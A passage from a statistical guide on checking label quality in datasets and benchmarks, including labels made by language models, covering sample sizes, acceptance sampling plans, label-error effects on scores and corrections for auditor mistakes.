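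A sample of 385 gives a margin of 5 points or better for a percentage calculated from the whole sample, but not for each label separately. If the team splits the 385 evenly over four labels, each label gets about 96 checks and a worst-case margin of 10 points.

A margin of 5 points is also a poor target when errors are rare. It suits an opinion poll in which support for each side is near 50%. For a dataset with about 5% errors, "5%, give or take 5 points" is consistent with both nearly perfect labels and labels that are wrong one time in ten. The actual margin with 385 checks is about 2.2 points, because p(1 − p) is much smaller than 0.25 at this error rate. For a single label with 96 checks, the margin is about 4.4 points, almost as large as the error rate itself.

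A team could cut the number of checks to 73 by entering an expected error rate of 5% in the formula and keeping the 5-point margin. But if the auditors find 4 errors in those 73 labels, the exact interval is 1.5% to 13.4%, which is probably too wide to help the team decide anything. The margin has to shrink along with the expected error rate. At an expected rate of 5%, a 2-point margin requires 457 checks and a 1-point margin requires 1,825, because halving the margin quadruples the number of checks. Plans that only accept or reject a batch can need fewer checks, but they don't estimate the error rate.

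For recall, n counts only the items that deserve the label. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 points takes about 145 such items. About 21% of the chat transcripts contain a false claim, so auditors who drew transcripts at random would have to read about 700 to find 145. If only 5% contained one, they would have to read 2,900. Finding these items is often the most laborious part of an audit, and a team that plans its sample around precision may not notice how much reading is needed until it tries to report recall.

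### How many labels projects have checked

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) is the most thorough survey of practice up to 2022. It covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets and records how each managed the quality of its labels. Only 18% of the papers with human annotation reported an error rate. Where people inspected only a sample of the dataset, the median sample size was 200. The mean was about 1,306 because a few samples were very large.

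None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Most used a round number, such as 100 or 200, or a percentage, such as 5%. The median reported error rate was 6%, and nearly all the rates had margins of error that were large by comparison. The survey advises inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. That advice follows from the formula above, which gives a margin of 2 percentage points for about 456 checks when 5% of labels are wrong.

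Datasets with automatic labels did worse. Of 293 papers whose labels came from software or existing sources, only 16 reported that people had checked the labels. Ten of the 16 gave error rates, which averaged 8.9%. The survey covers popular datasets from leading conferences, so practice elsewhere was probably no better.

One of the survey's examples is TACRED, a set of sentences labelled with the relations between people and organisations. The TACRED team inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later inspected every item and found 23.9% wrong. Chance can't explain the gap, although the survey presents it as a reason to inspect more items. The interval around 6.7% runs from about 4% to 10%, and at a true rate of 23.9% the first team should have found about 72 errors rather than 20. Either the first sample wasn't random or the two teams judged errors differently,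 and a larger sample would fix neither problem.

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers in eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, in 50 separate tasks. Eight of the tasks had no reported validation. In another case, humans checked only 50 of 68,000 posts (0.07%). Fifty is too few unless the dataset is barely larger than that. Checking 500 posts would have given a useful estimate, even though it would still have covered less than 1% of them.

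In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models and reported figures such as precision and recall, Anglin found that fewer than half included any measure of uncertainty. Two computer science papers, by Wu and colleagues and by Berriche and colleagues, do report Wilson confidence intervals, but two papers are too few to tell how common this is in the field.

### Sampling each label separately

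The transcript team sampled separately from the positive and negative labels. This method is called stratified sampling, and each group is a *stratum*. It guarantees that every stratum gets enough checks for its own estimate. A simple random sample of 500 transcripts would contain about 100 labelled positive, but only about 10 if the labeller had marked just 200 of the 10,000 positive.

Separate sampling is also useful for topics. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 positive transcripts are about tax law and that the labeller got all 40 wrong. A random sample of 100 positives would include none of them about 13% of the time. Otherwise, it would usually include only one to three, too few to reveal a pattern. A team that suspects tax law is difficult can make it a stratum and check 20 of the 40.

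Stratifying can also make the estimate of the overall error rate more precise, but only if error rates differ a lot between strata. In the transcript audit, the two labels have error rates of 8% and 3%, which are too similar for stratifying to help much. The margin of error for the overall 4% rate is 1.71 points when the two labels are sampled separately and 1.72 points with a simple random sample.

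Rare labels often need more checks than their share of the data would give them. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used a model to label distorted patterns of thinking in text, and experts then verified 101 items, or 4% of the data. The sample included every eligible item with a rare label and at most ten items for each common label. This ensures that experts check the rare labels, but ten checks give only a rough estimate of the error rate for a common label, which may account for most of the dataset. An overall error rate from such a sample would also need to be weighted by how common each label is.

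Research on search engines offers the best test of how much effort stratifying can save. Researchers score search engines against relevance judgements, which are labels for how well a document answers a query, and language models now write many of them. *A Cost-Effective Framework to Evaluate LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements* (Merlo, Marchesin et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating how closely a model's judgements match human ones with as few human checks as possible. The method draws one judgement at random, gets a human label for it, recalculates the interval around the estimate, and stops once that interval is narrow enough. Checking 16% of the judgements was enough for 95% confidence.

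The 16% figure wouldn't hold for a collection of a different size. In later tests on collections of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 judgements, the same random method needed between 451 and 1,534 checks, depending on the model and the collection. A collection ten times larger should need about the same number of checks, which would be a much smaller percentage of its labels.

*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, by Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, later compared several ways of dividing the judgements into strata, including by the probability the model gave to its label. The label itself was the best single predictor of whether a judgement was wrong, because the models made most of their mistakes on particular labels. Dividing by label meant that 12% to 76% fewer checks were needed to estimate the average size of the model's errors. In the best case,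 the number fell from about 1,045 to 246. Adding the model's probability raised the largest reduction to 86%, but the results were less stable.

Stratified sampling did badly on one collection when the aim was to estimate Cohen's kappa. The models had labelled more than 85% of the documents irrelevant, so one stratum held most of the documents. For Mistral 7B, simple random sampling needed 1,298 checks and stratified sampling needed at least 1,782. For Qwen3 30B, the stratified estimates averaged 0.13 to 0.15 when the true kappa was 0.21, an error larger than the 0.05 margin at which the procedure was meant to stop. Benchmarks with one dominant label are common, and a team auditing one should probably use stratified sampling to estimate error rates but not kappa.

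A team that copies the stopping rule should also set a minimum number of checks. The procedure uses the normal interval, which has zero width until a check finds an error, so a few correct labels at the start could otherwise end the audit.

### Errors that come in clusters

A hundred checks give less information than a hundred independent ones if the labels come in groups that tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the 100 audited positives came from 20 users, with five transcripts each. If the labeller gets one transcript wrong because the user is being sarcastic, it may get that user's other four wrong for the same reason, so the auditors learn little from checking them.

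Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (B − 1)ρ, where B is the number of checks per group and ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With five transcripts per user and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 100 checks are equivalent to about 56 independent ones. The confidence interval for 92% precision widens from roughly 85–96% to 82–97%.

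The loss in effective sample size grows quickly with group size. Anglin simulated a labeller with 90% accuracy and a ρ of about 0.1. With 30 texts per author, 600 texts from 20 authors give about as much information as 154 independent texts. Intervals that ignored the grouping were too narrow, and correcting for the effective sample size brought them close to the intended 95% coverage. When there were few authors, also correcting for the number of authors helped.

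Whether a team needs to correct for clustered errors depends on how it drew the sample and what it wants to claim. If it picks 100 transcripts at random from 2,000 and wants only the error rate of those 2,000, the ordinary confidence interval is sound even if errors cluster by user, because the random draw doesn't favour any user. The team needs the correction if auditors check whole groups at a time, or if it wants to claim that the labeller would do equally well on new users.

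Auditors often check whole groups, because judging all the labels in one long document is faster than opening many documents. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a benchmark on whether AI agents' actions break written policies, includes a follow-up review of 100 episodes containing 322 calls to software tools. Calls in the same episode share a user request and a set of policies, so a reviewer who misreads a policy may misjudge several at once. If ρ were 0.3, which is only a guess, the 322 calls would be about as informative as 193 independent ones. Klie and colleagues advise drawing whole units, such as sentences or images, and in their own tests they count a sentence as wrong if any label in it is wrong. This avoids overstating the sample size, but the resulting error rate describes sentences instead of individual labels.

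### When to check everything

For a small dataset, checking every label may take little more work than checking a good sample. A team with 600 items that follows the advice to inspect 500 might as well inspect the other 100, which removes sampling error and lets the team correct every mistake the auditors recognise.

A full check can also make sense for one part of a larger dataset. In one *MIRROR* experiment, which tested whether models notice flawed premises, some models scored 0% and others 100%. Faulty labels could have produced such extreme scores, so the auditor checked all 220 items. There were 35 disagreements, all caused by misread responses rather than labelling errors. Checking a sample of 25 would not have ruled out faulty labels.

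The best reason to check every label is that the team needs to correct the labels as well as measure their error rate. In the full review of *ATBench*, for example, two reviewers examined every record independently, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only 5 of the 1,000 verdicts but 165 of the finer labels: 64 for the source of the risk, 67 for the type of failure and 34 for the harm. The changes to the finer labels affected 129 records, about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

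A random sample of 100 records would have missed all five wrong verdicts 59% of the time. Missing them would have done little damage, because a verdict error rate of 0.5% hardly affects a model's score. The same sample would have included about 13 of the 129 records with wrong finer labels, enough to show a serious problem, but correcting those 13 would have left about 116 records with errors. A sample would therefore have been enough for the verdicts, but the finer labels needed a full review or a better labeller.

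Reviewing every label removes sampling error, but the reviewers can still make mistakes. Three other annotators later labelled 50 of the unsafe records in *ATBench* independently. Their labels matched the final ones about 85% of the time for the source of the risk and for the harm, but only 67% of the time for the type of failure. Different reviewers might well have changed a different set of failure labels.

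## Setting the threshold that triggers relabelling

The auditors of the chat transcripts found 92 of 100 positive labels correct. If the team's rule is to relabel when fewer than 90 are correct, the batch passes. Passing doesn't guarantee that at least 90% of the labels are right, because the rule applies only to the sample. The team has to choose two numbers: the highest error rate it can accept in the benchmark, and the number of errors in the sample that will trigger relabelling. If it uses 10% for both, many bad batches will pass.

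### How often a bad batch passes

The rule allows up to 10 errors in 100 checks. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the probability of passing is the probability of finding anywhere from 0 to 10 errors:

P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), for k from 0 to 10

The table gives the result at several true error rates for this audit and two others that also require 90% of the checked labels to be correct.

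| True error rate | 20 checks, at most 2 errors | 100 checks, at most 10 errors | 500 checks, at most 50 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% pass | 99% pass | over 99% pass |
| 8% | 79% | 82% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% | 58% | 54% |
| 12% | 56% | 33% | 9% |
| 15% | 40% | 10% | under 1% |

The audit's *operating characteristic curve* plots the probability of passing against the true error rate. If perfect auditors checked every label, the curve would stay at 100% up to an error rate of 10% and then drop immediately to zero. With 500 checks, it falls steeply around 10%, but with 20 checks it falls so gradually that a batch with 15% errors still passes 40% of the time.

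*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes such a rule by its sample size n and its acceptance number c, which is the most errors a passing sample can contain. More checks make the curve steeper, but a batch exactly at the limit of 10% errors still passes more than half the time in all three audits. A team that wants to reject such batches reliably needs a stricter cut-off. With 100 checks, it could require at least 96 correct labels instead of 90, and a batch with 10% errors would then pass only 2.4% of the time. But a batch with 5% errors, which the team would be happy to keep, would fail 56% of the time. The only way to reduce both kinds of mistake is to check more labels.

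### Two error rates and two risks

Acceptance sampling is a method from manufacturing for choosing n and c together. Klie and colleagues propose using it for dataset labels. The team starts with an error rate it would be glad to accept, p_a, and a higher one that it wants to reject, p_r. It then limits two risks:

- The *producer's risk*, α, is the probability that a batch with an error rate of p_a fails.
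- The *consumer's risk*, β, is the probability that a batch with an error rate of p_r passes.

The terms "producer's risk" and "consumer's risk" come from manufacturing, where the supplier loses money if the buyer rejects good stock and the buyer loses money if bad stock is accepted. For a benchmark, the team bears the producer's risk, because it has to pay for another audit and may change a prompt that was working well. Everyone who later relies on the scores bears the consumer's risk. Both risks are typically between 1% and 20%, according to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute.

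If X is the number of errors in the sample, the plan has to satisfy two inequalities:

P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α, when the true error rate is p_a

P(X ≤ c) ≤ β, when the true error rate is p_r

Public health researchers use the same method under the name lot quality assurance sampling, but some swap α and β. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* and *Bayes-LQAS* both use α for the risk of passing a bad batch. Anyone who copies a plan from that literature should check which risk each letter stands for.

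*Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* contains a plan that would suit a label audit well. Health officials wanted to know whether each clinic's register matched its patients' treatment cards. They regarded 95% agreement as good and 85% as bad, and they allowed a 10% chance of failing a good clinic and a 5% chance of passing a bad one. The smallest plan that meets both conditions is to check 76 records and allow at most 6 discrepancies. A clinic with 7 or more would have all its records reviewed.

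The search for the smallest plan starts with c = 0 and raises it one step at a time. For each c, the condition on good batches sets a maximum number of checks, because a longer audit gives even a good batch more chances to exceed c errors. The condition on bad batches sets a minimum. The search ends when the minimum is no larger than the maximum. For the officials' four numbers, some of the steps look like this:

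| Errors allowed (c) | Most checks that keep α within 10% | Fewest checks that keep β within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 63 | 68 |
| 6 | 78 | 76 |

No plan works with c = 5, because it would need at least 68 checks and at most 63. With c = 6, any number of checks from 76 to 78 works, so the smallest plan has 76.

The plan offers no guarantee for batches with error rates between these two, a range Klie and colleagues call the indifference zone. A batch with 8% errors, like the positive transcript labels, would pass this audit about 59% of the time. A team that does not want to accept 8% errors would need to set p_r at 8%, which requires more checks.

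As with confidence intervals, clustered errors weaken these figures: if auditors check whole groups of related items, both risks will be higher than planned.

The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad batch passes. The chance that a passed batch is bad is different, because it also depends on how common bad batches are. Klie and colleagues blur this distinction by writing that an accepted batch has an error rate below p_a "with a chance of β". Suppose every batch has an error rate of either 5% (good) or 15% (bad). Under the 76-check plan, good batches pass 91% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time. If half of all batches are bad, about 5% of those that pass are bad. If 90% of all batches are bad, perhaps because the prompt is poor, about a third of those that pass are bad, even though the consumer's risk is still 5%.

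### Stopping the audit early

In the plans so far, the auditors check the whole sample before deciding whether to relabel, which is called *single sampling*. But if the first 20 labels include 10 errors, there is little point in checking the other 56. Two variants require fewer checks when the answer is clear early.

In *double sampling*, the auditors check a smaller first sample. The batch passes if they find few errors and fails if they find many. If the number is in between, they check a second sample and decide based on the combined total. They can also stop partway through the second sample once the total exceeds the limit.

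*Sequential sampling* allows a decision after every check. The usual method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well the two error rates explain the results so far. After m checks with k errors, the ratio is

R = (p_r ÷ p_a)^k × ((1 − p_r) ÷ (1 − p_a))^(m − k)

The batch fails once R reaches (1 − β) ÷ α and passes once R falls to β ÷ (1 − α). With the Malawi officials' numbers, these limits are 9.5 and 0.056, each error multiplies R by 3, and each correct label multiplies it by about 0.89. If the first 26 labels are all correct, the audit can stop and pass the batch. One error raises the requirement to 36 correct labels. Three errors within the first 12 checks are enough to fail the batch.

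When the true error rate lies between p_a and p_r, R may stay between the two limits for a long time. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend stopping at the single plan's sample size and applying its cut-off.

They tested these methods on two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL 2003 is a set of news sentences with labels for names of people, places and organisations, and 217 of its 3,380 sentences (6.4%) contain an error. IMDB is a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, of which 499 out of 24,799 labels (2.0%) are wrong. Under the strict settings, 1% errors were acceptable and 3% unacceptable, with a producer's risk of 1% and a consumer's risk of 10%. Under the relaxed settings, the error rates were 2% and 5% and the risks 5% and 20%. Klie and colleagues simulated 1,000 audits of each kind and recorded the average number of checks:

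| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sampling | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sampling, with early stopping | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential sampling, with a cap | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Estimating the error rate | 803–1,389 | 288–443 | 992–1,993 | 260–501 |

The last row is the number of checks needed for a confidence interval with a margin of 1 percentage point (strict) or 2 points (relaxed). It is a range because the calculation requires a guess at the true error rate.

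Almost all the CoNLL audits correctly rejected the dataset, because its 6.4% error rate is above both unacceptable rates. Sequential sampling needed fewer than 100 checks because the labels were clearly bad. IMDB's 2.0% error rate falls between the strict settings' acceptable rate of 1% and unacceptable rate of 3%, so the verdict varied from one simulated audit to the next, and even sequential sampling needed 462 checks on average. Under the relaxed settings, most of the audits accepted IMDB.

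Sequential sampling can reduce the number of checks, but only in some cases. For IMDB under the relaxed settings, estimating the error rate could take only 260 checks, compared with 305 for single sampling and about 620 for sequential sampling without a cap. An estimate is also more useful than a verdict because the team can publish it. Sequential sampling makes the most sense for a first look at a new prompt, when the labels may be obviously good or obviously bad.

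These plans need recalculating before reuse, because the published sample sizes don't match the stated settings. For a batch of 1,000 labels, the strict settings require 360 checks with at most 7 errors, but the paper gives 428 with at most 8, which would be right for a consumer's risk of 5% instead of 10%. The relaxed settings require 175 checks with at most 6 errors, but the paper gives 425 with at most 8. That can't be right, because a batch with an acceptable 2% of errors would fail about half the time. The 425 is probably a misprint for 245, which fits a consumer's risk of 10% instead of 20%. The sample sizes in the table also seem to be based on these lower risks. With the stated 20%, for example, single sampling of IMDB would take about 225 checks instead of 305.

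### From the benchmark's purpose to an error limit

The formulas take p_a and p_r as given, so the team has to choose them separately. The best starting point is how wrong labels affect the benchmark's scores.

Take a yes-or-no test and a model that truly gets a share a of the items right. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with which items the model gets wrong. The model's output matches the label if both are right or if both are wrong, so

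score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

A model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 87.8% on a test with 8% wrong labels. For two models with true accuracies a₁ and a₂, the term e cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

measured gap = (a₁ − a₂)(1 − 2e)

With 8% wrong labels, every gap between models shrinks by 16%. The better model still scores higher on average, but a smaller gap is harder to tell apart from chance. If two models answer the same yes-or-no items, wrong labels change which model is marked correct where they disagree, but not how often they disagree. The number of test items needed to detect the gap therefore grows by a factor of about 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of wrong labels.

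| Label error rate | Score of a model with 95% true accuracy | Measured size of a 5-point gap | Extra test items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 4.9 points | 4% |
| 2% | 93.2% | 4.8 points | 9% |
| 4% | 91.4% | 4.6 points | 18% |
| 8% | 87.8% | 4.2 points | 42% |
| 15% | 81.5% | 3.5 points | 104% |

The shrinkage is smaller when items have more than two possible answers, because a model that gets an item wrong is less likely to match the wrong label by chance. With k equally likely options, the factor is 1 − ek ÷ (k − 1). If 8% of labels are wrong, the factor is 0.89 for four options, compared with 0.84 for two.

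The right limit depends on what the benchmark is for. If a test has thousands of items and is meant to rank models 5 or 10 points apart, 8% wrong labels may do little harm, provided the errors are independent of the models. If people will quote the score as a model's accuracy, the limit has to be much lower. A model with 95% true accuracy loses about 0.9 points for every 1% of labels that are wrong, so to keep its score within 2 points of the truth, the label error rate must be at most 2.2%. A test meant to distinguish a 99% model from a 98% model probably needs an even lower limit.

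A different limit applies if the team only wants a count. In the example, the labeller marked 2,000 transcripts as containing a false claim, when 2,080 did. Although 4% of the labels are wrong, the count is off by only 0.8% of the transcripts, because the 160 wrong positives partly cancel out the 240 misses. Pinterest's system for measuring harmful content also produces a count, but it has separate limits for errors in the count and errors in individual labels. Dobi and colleagues explain that a new metric goes live only if the language model's estimate is close enough to one based on the majority vote of three people, and the quality of its individual decisions is also close enough to theirs. The limits vary by policy.

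Pinterest also sets its threshold relative to human performance instead of at a fixed percentage. In internal tests, the language model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of the human reviewers'. A relative threshold avoids requiring the model to be more accurate than people, but a model that meets it can still be too inaccurate for a benchmark if the human reviewers are often wrong.

Suppose the transcript team decides that a system with 95% true accuracy should lose no more than 4.5 points to bad labels. That makes 5% the unacceptable error rate. The team would be happy with 2%, and it accepts a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%. It can meet these conditions by drawing 305 transcripts at random from all 10,000 and allowing at most 10 errors. The pass mark for the sample is therefore 96.7% correct labels, which is higher than the 95% the team wants for the full set.

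The current labels would probably fail this audit. If 4% of them are wrong, they meet the 5% limit but would pass only 32% of the time. The team could fail fewer adequate batches by raising p_a from 2% to 3%, but it would then have to check many more labels to keep the consumer's risk at 10%.

### When wrong labels favour some models

All of this assumes that a model's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, which is often doubtful when the labeller is itself a language model.

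If 8% of the labels are wrong, two models with a true accuracy of 95% can get very different scores. The first model's mistakes are independent of the labeller's, so it scores 87.8%. The second resembles the labeller and makes the same mistake on half of the wrongly labelled items. Those shared mistakes are 4% of the test and count as correct. Its other mistakes, 1% of the test, are on correctly labelled items. It therefore matches the label on 91% of the test by being right and on 4% by being wrong, for a score of 95%. This is about 7 points above the first model, and it would also exceed the 89.5% scored by an independent model with a true accuracy of 97%.

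An audit can't reveal this problem, because the label error rate is 8% in both cases. The 1 − 2e rule is therefore too optimistic when the labeller is related to the models being tested, and the team should set a stricter limit. The team could also use a labeller from a different developer, although models from different developers can still share mistakes.

Independence can fail in a less obvious way when the labeller errs more often on one class than the other. In the transcript example, the labeller missed 240 of the 2,080 transcripts that contain a false claim (11.5%) but wrongly flagged only 160 of the other 7,920 (2%). Suppose two systems are each wrong on 500 transcripts, one only by missing false claims and the other only by raising false alarms. Even if their mistakes are random within each group, the first would score about 92.2% and the second about 91.2%. The first scores higher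 because its mistakes are more likely to match the labeller's, and a mistake that matches the label is counted as correct.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* tested how model rankings change as wrong labels become more common. The researchers gradually removed correctly labelled items from image test sets, which raised the share of wrong labels, and at each step scored a range of models on both the original and the corrected labels. At some error rates, pairs of models changed places. The original labels tended to favour newer and more flexible models at every error rate, whether or not those models also did best on the corrected labels. If the label errors had been independent of the models, both sets of labels would have produced the same ranking, apart from chance. Rankings on the full test sets held up, so a low error rate offers some protection,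 but it doesn't guarantee the correct order for models with similar scores.

### Thresholds in use

Published thresholds range from about 50% to well over 90% correct. Much of that variation comes from differences in what people checked and what the labels were for.

*MultiWorldBench*, a test of video models that simulate a shared game world, applies its 10% limit to a 20% sample of each batch of human judgements. Three annotators each compared 300 pairs of videos. The paper doesn't state the batch size, but if a batch was one annotator's 300 judgements, the inspectors would have checked 60 and allowed 6 errors. A batch with 15% wrong judgements would then have passed about 16% of the time. That is probably acceptable here, because the judgements are used to check whether the benchmark's automatic scores rank four systems in the same order as people do, and the best system was far ahead of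 the rest. The same rule would be too loose for the answer key of a test that compares models a few points apart.

The 10% limit for bridge damage worked well for Farronato and colleagues, mainly because the bad batches were bad enough to fail almost any audit. Eight of the 15 batches failed their first review, with up to 49% false alarms and up to 42% missed defects. The researchers also reviewed the first five batches completely, partly to check whether a 10% sample would have been accurate. In the last audit before acceptance, the average was about 3% false alarms and 4% misses, well below the limit. But error rates varied widely by type of damage. They were below 1% for clearly defined kinds, while reviewers found that up to 10% of the hardest defects, such as faint rust or algae, were missing from the labels.

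Shi, He and colleagues (2025) set different standards for training and test labels in *DSEBench*, a benchmark for dataset search engines. People labelled all 7,415 test items, with two annotators for each and a third where they disagreed. A language model, GLM-3-Turbo, labelled 337,976 training items. Its labels were right only 73% of the time on whether the dataset fit the query and 69% on whether it was similar to the example dataset. The researchers then removed labels that looked implausible, such as "relevant" for a dataset that contained hardly any of the query's words. They checked 3,378 items by hand and estimated that more than 85% of the remaining labels were correct, which they judged good enough for training. With that many checks, the sampling error is small. But the filtering removed so many labels that only 122,585 training items (36%) kept all of theirs.

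Whether 15% wrong labels are acceptable for training depends on the kind of error. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a small text classifier on 2,818 questions after corrupting some of the labels. With 10% random errors, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 86.7%, a difference well within the range of chance. With 20% random errors, it fell by 3.4 points. With 20% errors that a labeller might plausibly make, such as marking login questions as password questions, it fell by 7.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain. A language model's mistakes are more likely to resemble the plausible errors than the random ones, so the results for random errors probably understate the harm from a model's wrong labels.

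Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) set the lowest threshold in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They collected 34 Chinese-language datasets, had three language models vote on the correct label for each item, and kept the items where the vote matched the original label. They drew 500 of the remaining, disputed items at random and had a person judge whether each original label was correct, wrong or ambiguous. If more than 50% of these labels were correct, they regarded the dataset as high quality and selected 20% of its disputed items for a further human check.

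The 50% pass mark applied only to the labels most likely to be wrong, and would be far too low for a random sample of the whole dataset. If the models disputed 10% of a dataset and half of the disputed labels were correct, the wrong ones would make up only 5% of all the labels. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody checked the items on which the models agreed with the original label. The 50% figure therefore reflects how often the models raise false alarms more than it reflects the quality of the dataset.

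## When the human check is itself wrong

The calculations so far assume that the auditors' verdicts are correct. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which labels the team sampled, but not for mistakes in judging them. If the auditors miss half of the labeller's errors, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong error rate.

### Three checks of one dataset

Human checks of the same dataset can give very different results. The estimated error rate of TACRED rose from 6.7% in one check to 23.9% in a later one. *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (Zhang et al., 2017) introduced the dataset, which is used to train and test software that extracts facts from text. Each sentence has two marked phrases, such as a person and a city. Crowdworkers chose the relation between them from a list, or chose "no relation", which accounts for about four-fifths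 of the labels.

According to *TACRED Data Collection and Validation*, the supplement to that paper, one of the authors made the first estimate by examining 300 labels. The supplement also reports that when five crowdworkers each labelled the same 761 items, all five agreed on only 74.2% of them.

In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had other crowdworkers relabel the whole TACRED dataset. The new labels differed from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in sampling.

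Part of the explanation could be that the check used a laxer standard. Zhang et al. describe it only as a manual examination, so the author may have seen each label and judged whether it was defensible. A label is more likely to pass that test than to match one the author chose independently. But if missed errors were the whole explanation, the author would have caught only 28% of the wrong labels.

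The two checks may also have used different criteria. Stoica and colleagues found that about 5% of 1,000 random sentences had a phrase tagged with the wrong type, such as a law centre tagged as a person. The original crowdworkers saw only relations that fitted the tagged types, so the right answer was often missing from their list. An auditor judging whether the crowdworkers picked the best available option would accept many labels that an auditor judging whether the label is true would reject.

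Changed definitions probably explain more. In "Holly shows off her jewelry", "Holly" and "her" are the same person, and the original guidelines were unclear about how to label such pairs. They make up nearly 10% of TACRED, and most must have been labelled "no relation", because the other candidate labels were very rare. Stoica and colleagues created an "identity" relation for them. This alone could account for up to 10 of the 23.9 percentage points. They also widened "headquartered in" to cover any branch or office, which turned many more "no relation" labels into relations.

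A check that kept the original guidelines supports this explanation. In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) ran 49 models on the 38,140 sentences in the development and test sets. Trained linguists then reviewed about 5,000 sentences that at least half of the models had got wrong, and changed the label in about 51% of them. Because that figure covers only the hardest sentences, it is a poor guide to the dataset as a whole. In a control group of sentences that most models had got right, the linguists changed only 8% to 9% of the labels.

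The linguists changed 2,570 labels on the hard sentences, which is 6.7% of the two sets and happens to match Zhang et al.'s estimate. The true error rate must be higher, because the easier sentences contain errors too. If 9% of the remaining sentences with a relation were mislabelled, the total would be about 8%. Errors among the easy "no relation" sentences could raise it much further. The test set's control group had only 20 of these sentences, and although the linguists changed none of their labels, up to 14% of such labels could still be wrong. An error rate of 8% to 18% therefore seems plausible under the original definitions, and Zhang et al.'s estimate may have been much less wrong than the 23.9% suggests.

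The direction of the changes also differs. Alt and colleagues most often replaced a relation with "no relation" (49% of their changes). Stoica and colleagues mostly replaced "no relation" with a relation (75%), as one would expect after widening several definitions. Alt and colleagues looked mainly at hard sentences, which may explain part of the difference.

Stoica and colleagues trained and tested three models on the old labels and then on the new ones. The models' average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose by 14.3 points. It still rose by about 7 points on the relations whose definitions had stayed the same, so redefinition doesn't explain the whole gain. Some of the gain may come from the removal of ambiguous sentences, but the old labels probably also contained many real mistakes.

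The new labels also contain errors. Stoica and colleagues mixed in one sentence with a known answer for every four without, and kept the work of people who got more than 80% of the known ones right. Their workers agreed with each other 82.3% of the time. The 23.9% is therefore how often two sets of fallible labels, produced under different rules, disagreed.

### Correcting for the auditors' mistakes

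If a team knows how often its auditors err, it can correct the audit result. Let p be the true share of wrong labels. The auditors' *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of wrong labels that they mark as wrong, and their *specificity*, Sp, is the share of correct labels that they accept. The observed error rate, q, combines the errors they catch with the correct labels they reject by mistake:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

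Collecting the terms in p gives q = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1), and therefore

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. If Se + Sp = 1, the auditors reject wrong and correct labels at the same rate, so the audit can't be used to estimate the label error rate and the formula divides by zero.

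The auditors of the chat transcripts rejected 8% of the positive labels. The true error rate could be quite different:

| Wrong labels that auditors catch | Correct labels that auditors reject | True error rate if they reject 8% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8% |
| 80% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 16% |
| 80% | 2% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 5% | 4% |

A small rate of false alarms has a large effect because auditors see many more correct labels than wrong ones. In the fourth row, the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

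Missed errors can easily make a bad batch pass. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong and the team allows at most 10 errors in 100 checks. With perfect auditors, the batch passes 10% of the time. If the auditors miss half of the errors and raise no false alarms, they find errors in 7.5% of labels on average, and the batch passes 87% of the time. Checking 500 labels and allowing 50 errors makes the problem worse. Perfect auditors would almost never pass this batch, but these auditors would pass it 98% of the time, because in a larger sample the error rate they find is more likely to be close to 7.5%, which is below the 10% limit.

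To estimate auditors' sensitivity and specificity, a team can mix in items whose correct labels it has established with particular care, and show some of them with a wrong label. A precise estimate takes a fair number of these items. If the auditors catch 32 of 40 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 91%. If they raise no false alarms, an observed error rate of 8% would then mean a true rate between 8.8% and 12.4%, ignoring sampling error in the 8%. Planted errors also need to resemble the labeller's real ones. If they are easier to spot, the team will overestimate sensitivity and correct too little.

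The correction also widens the confidence interval. For 8 errors in 100 checks, the uncorrected interval is 3.5% to 15.2%. If the auditors catch exactly half of the errors, the correction doubles both ends, to about 7% and 30%. Adding a second, careful auditor may therefore be more useful than correcting for a single careless one.

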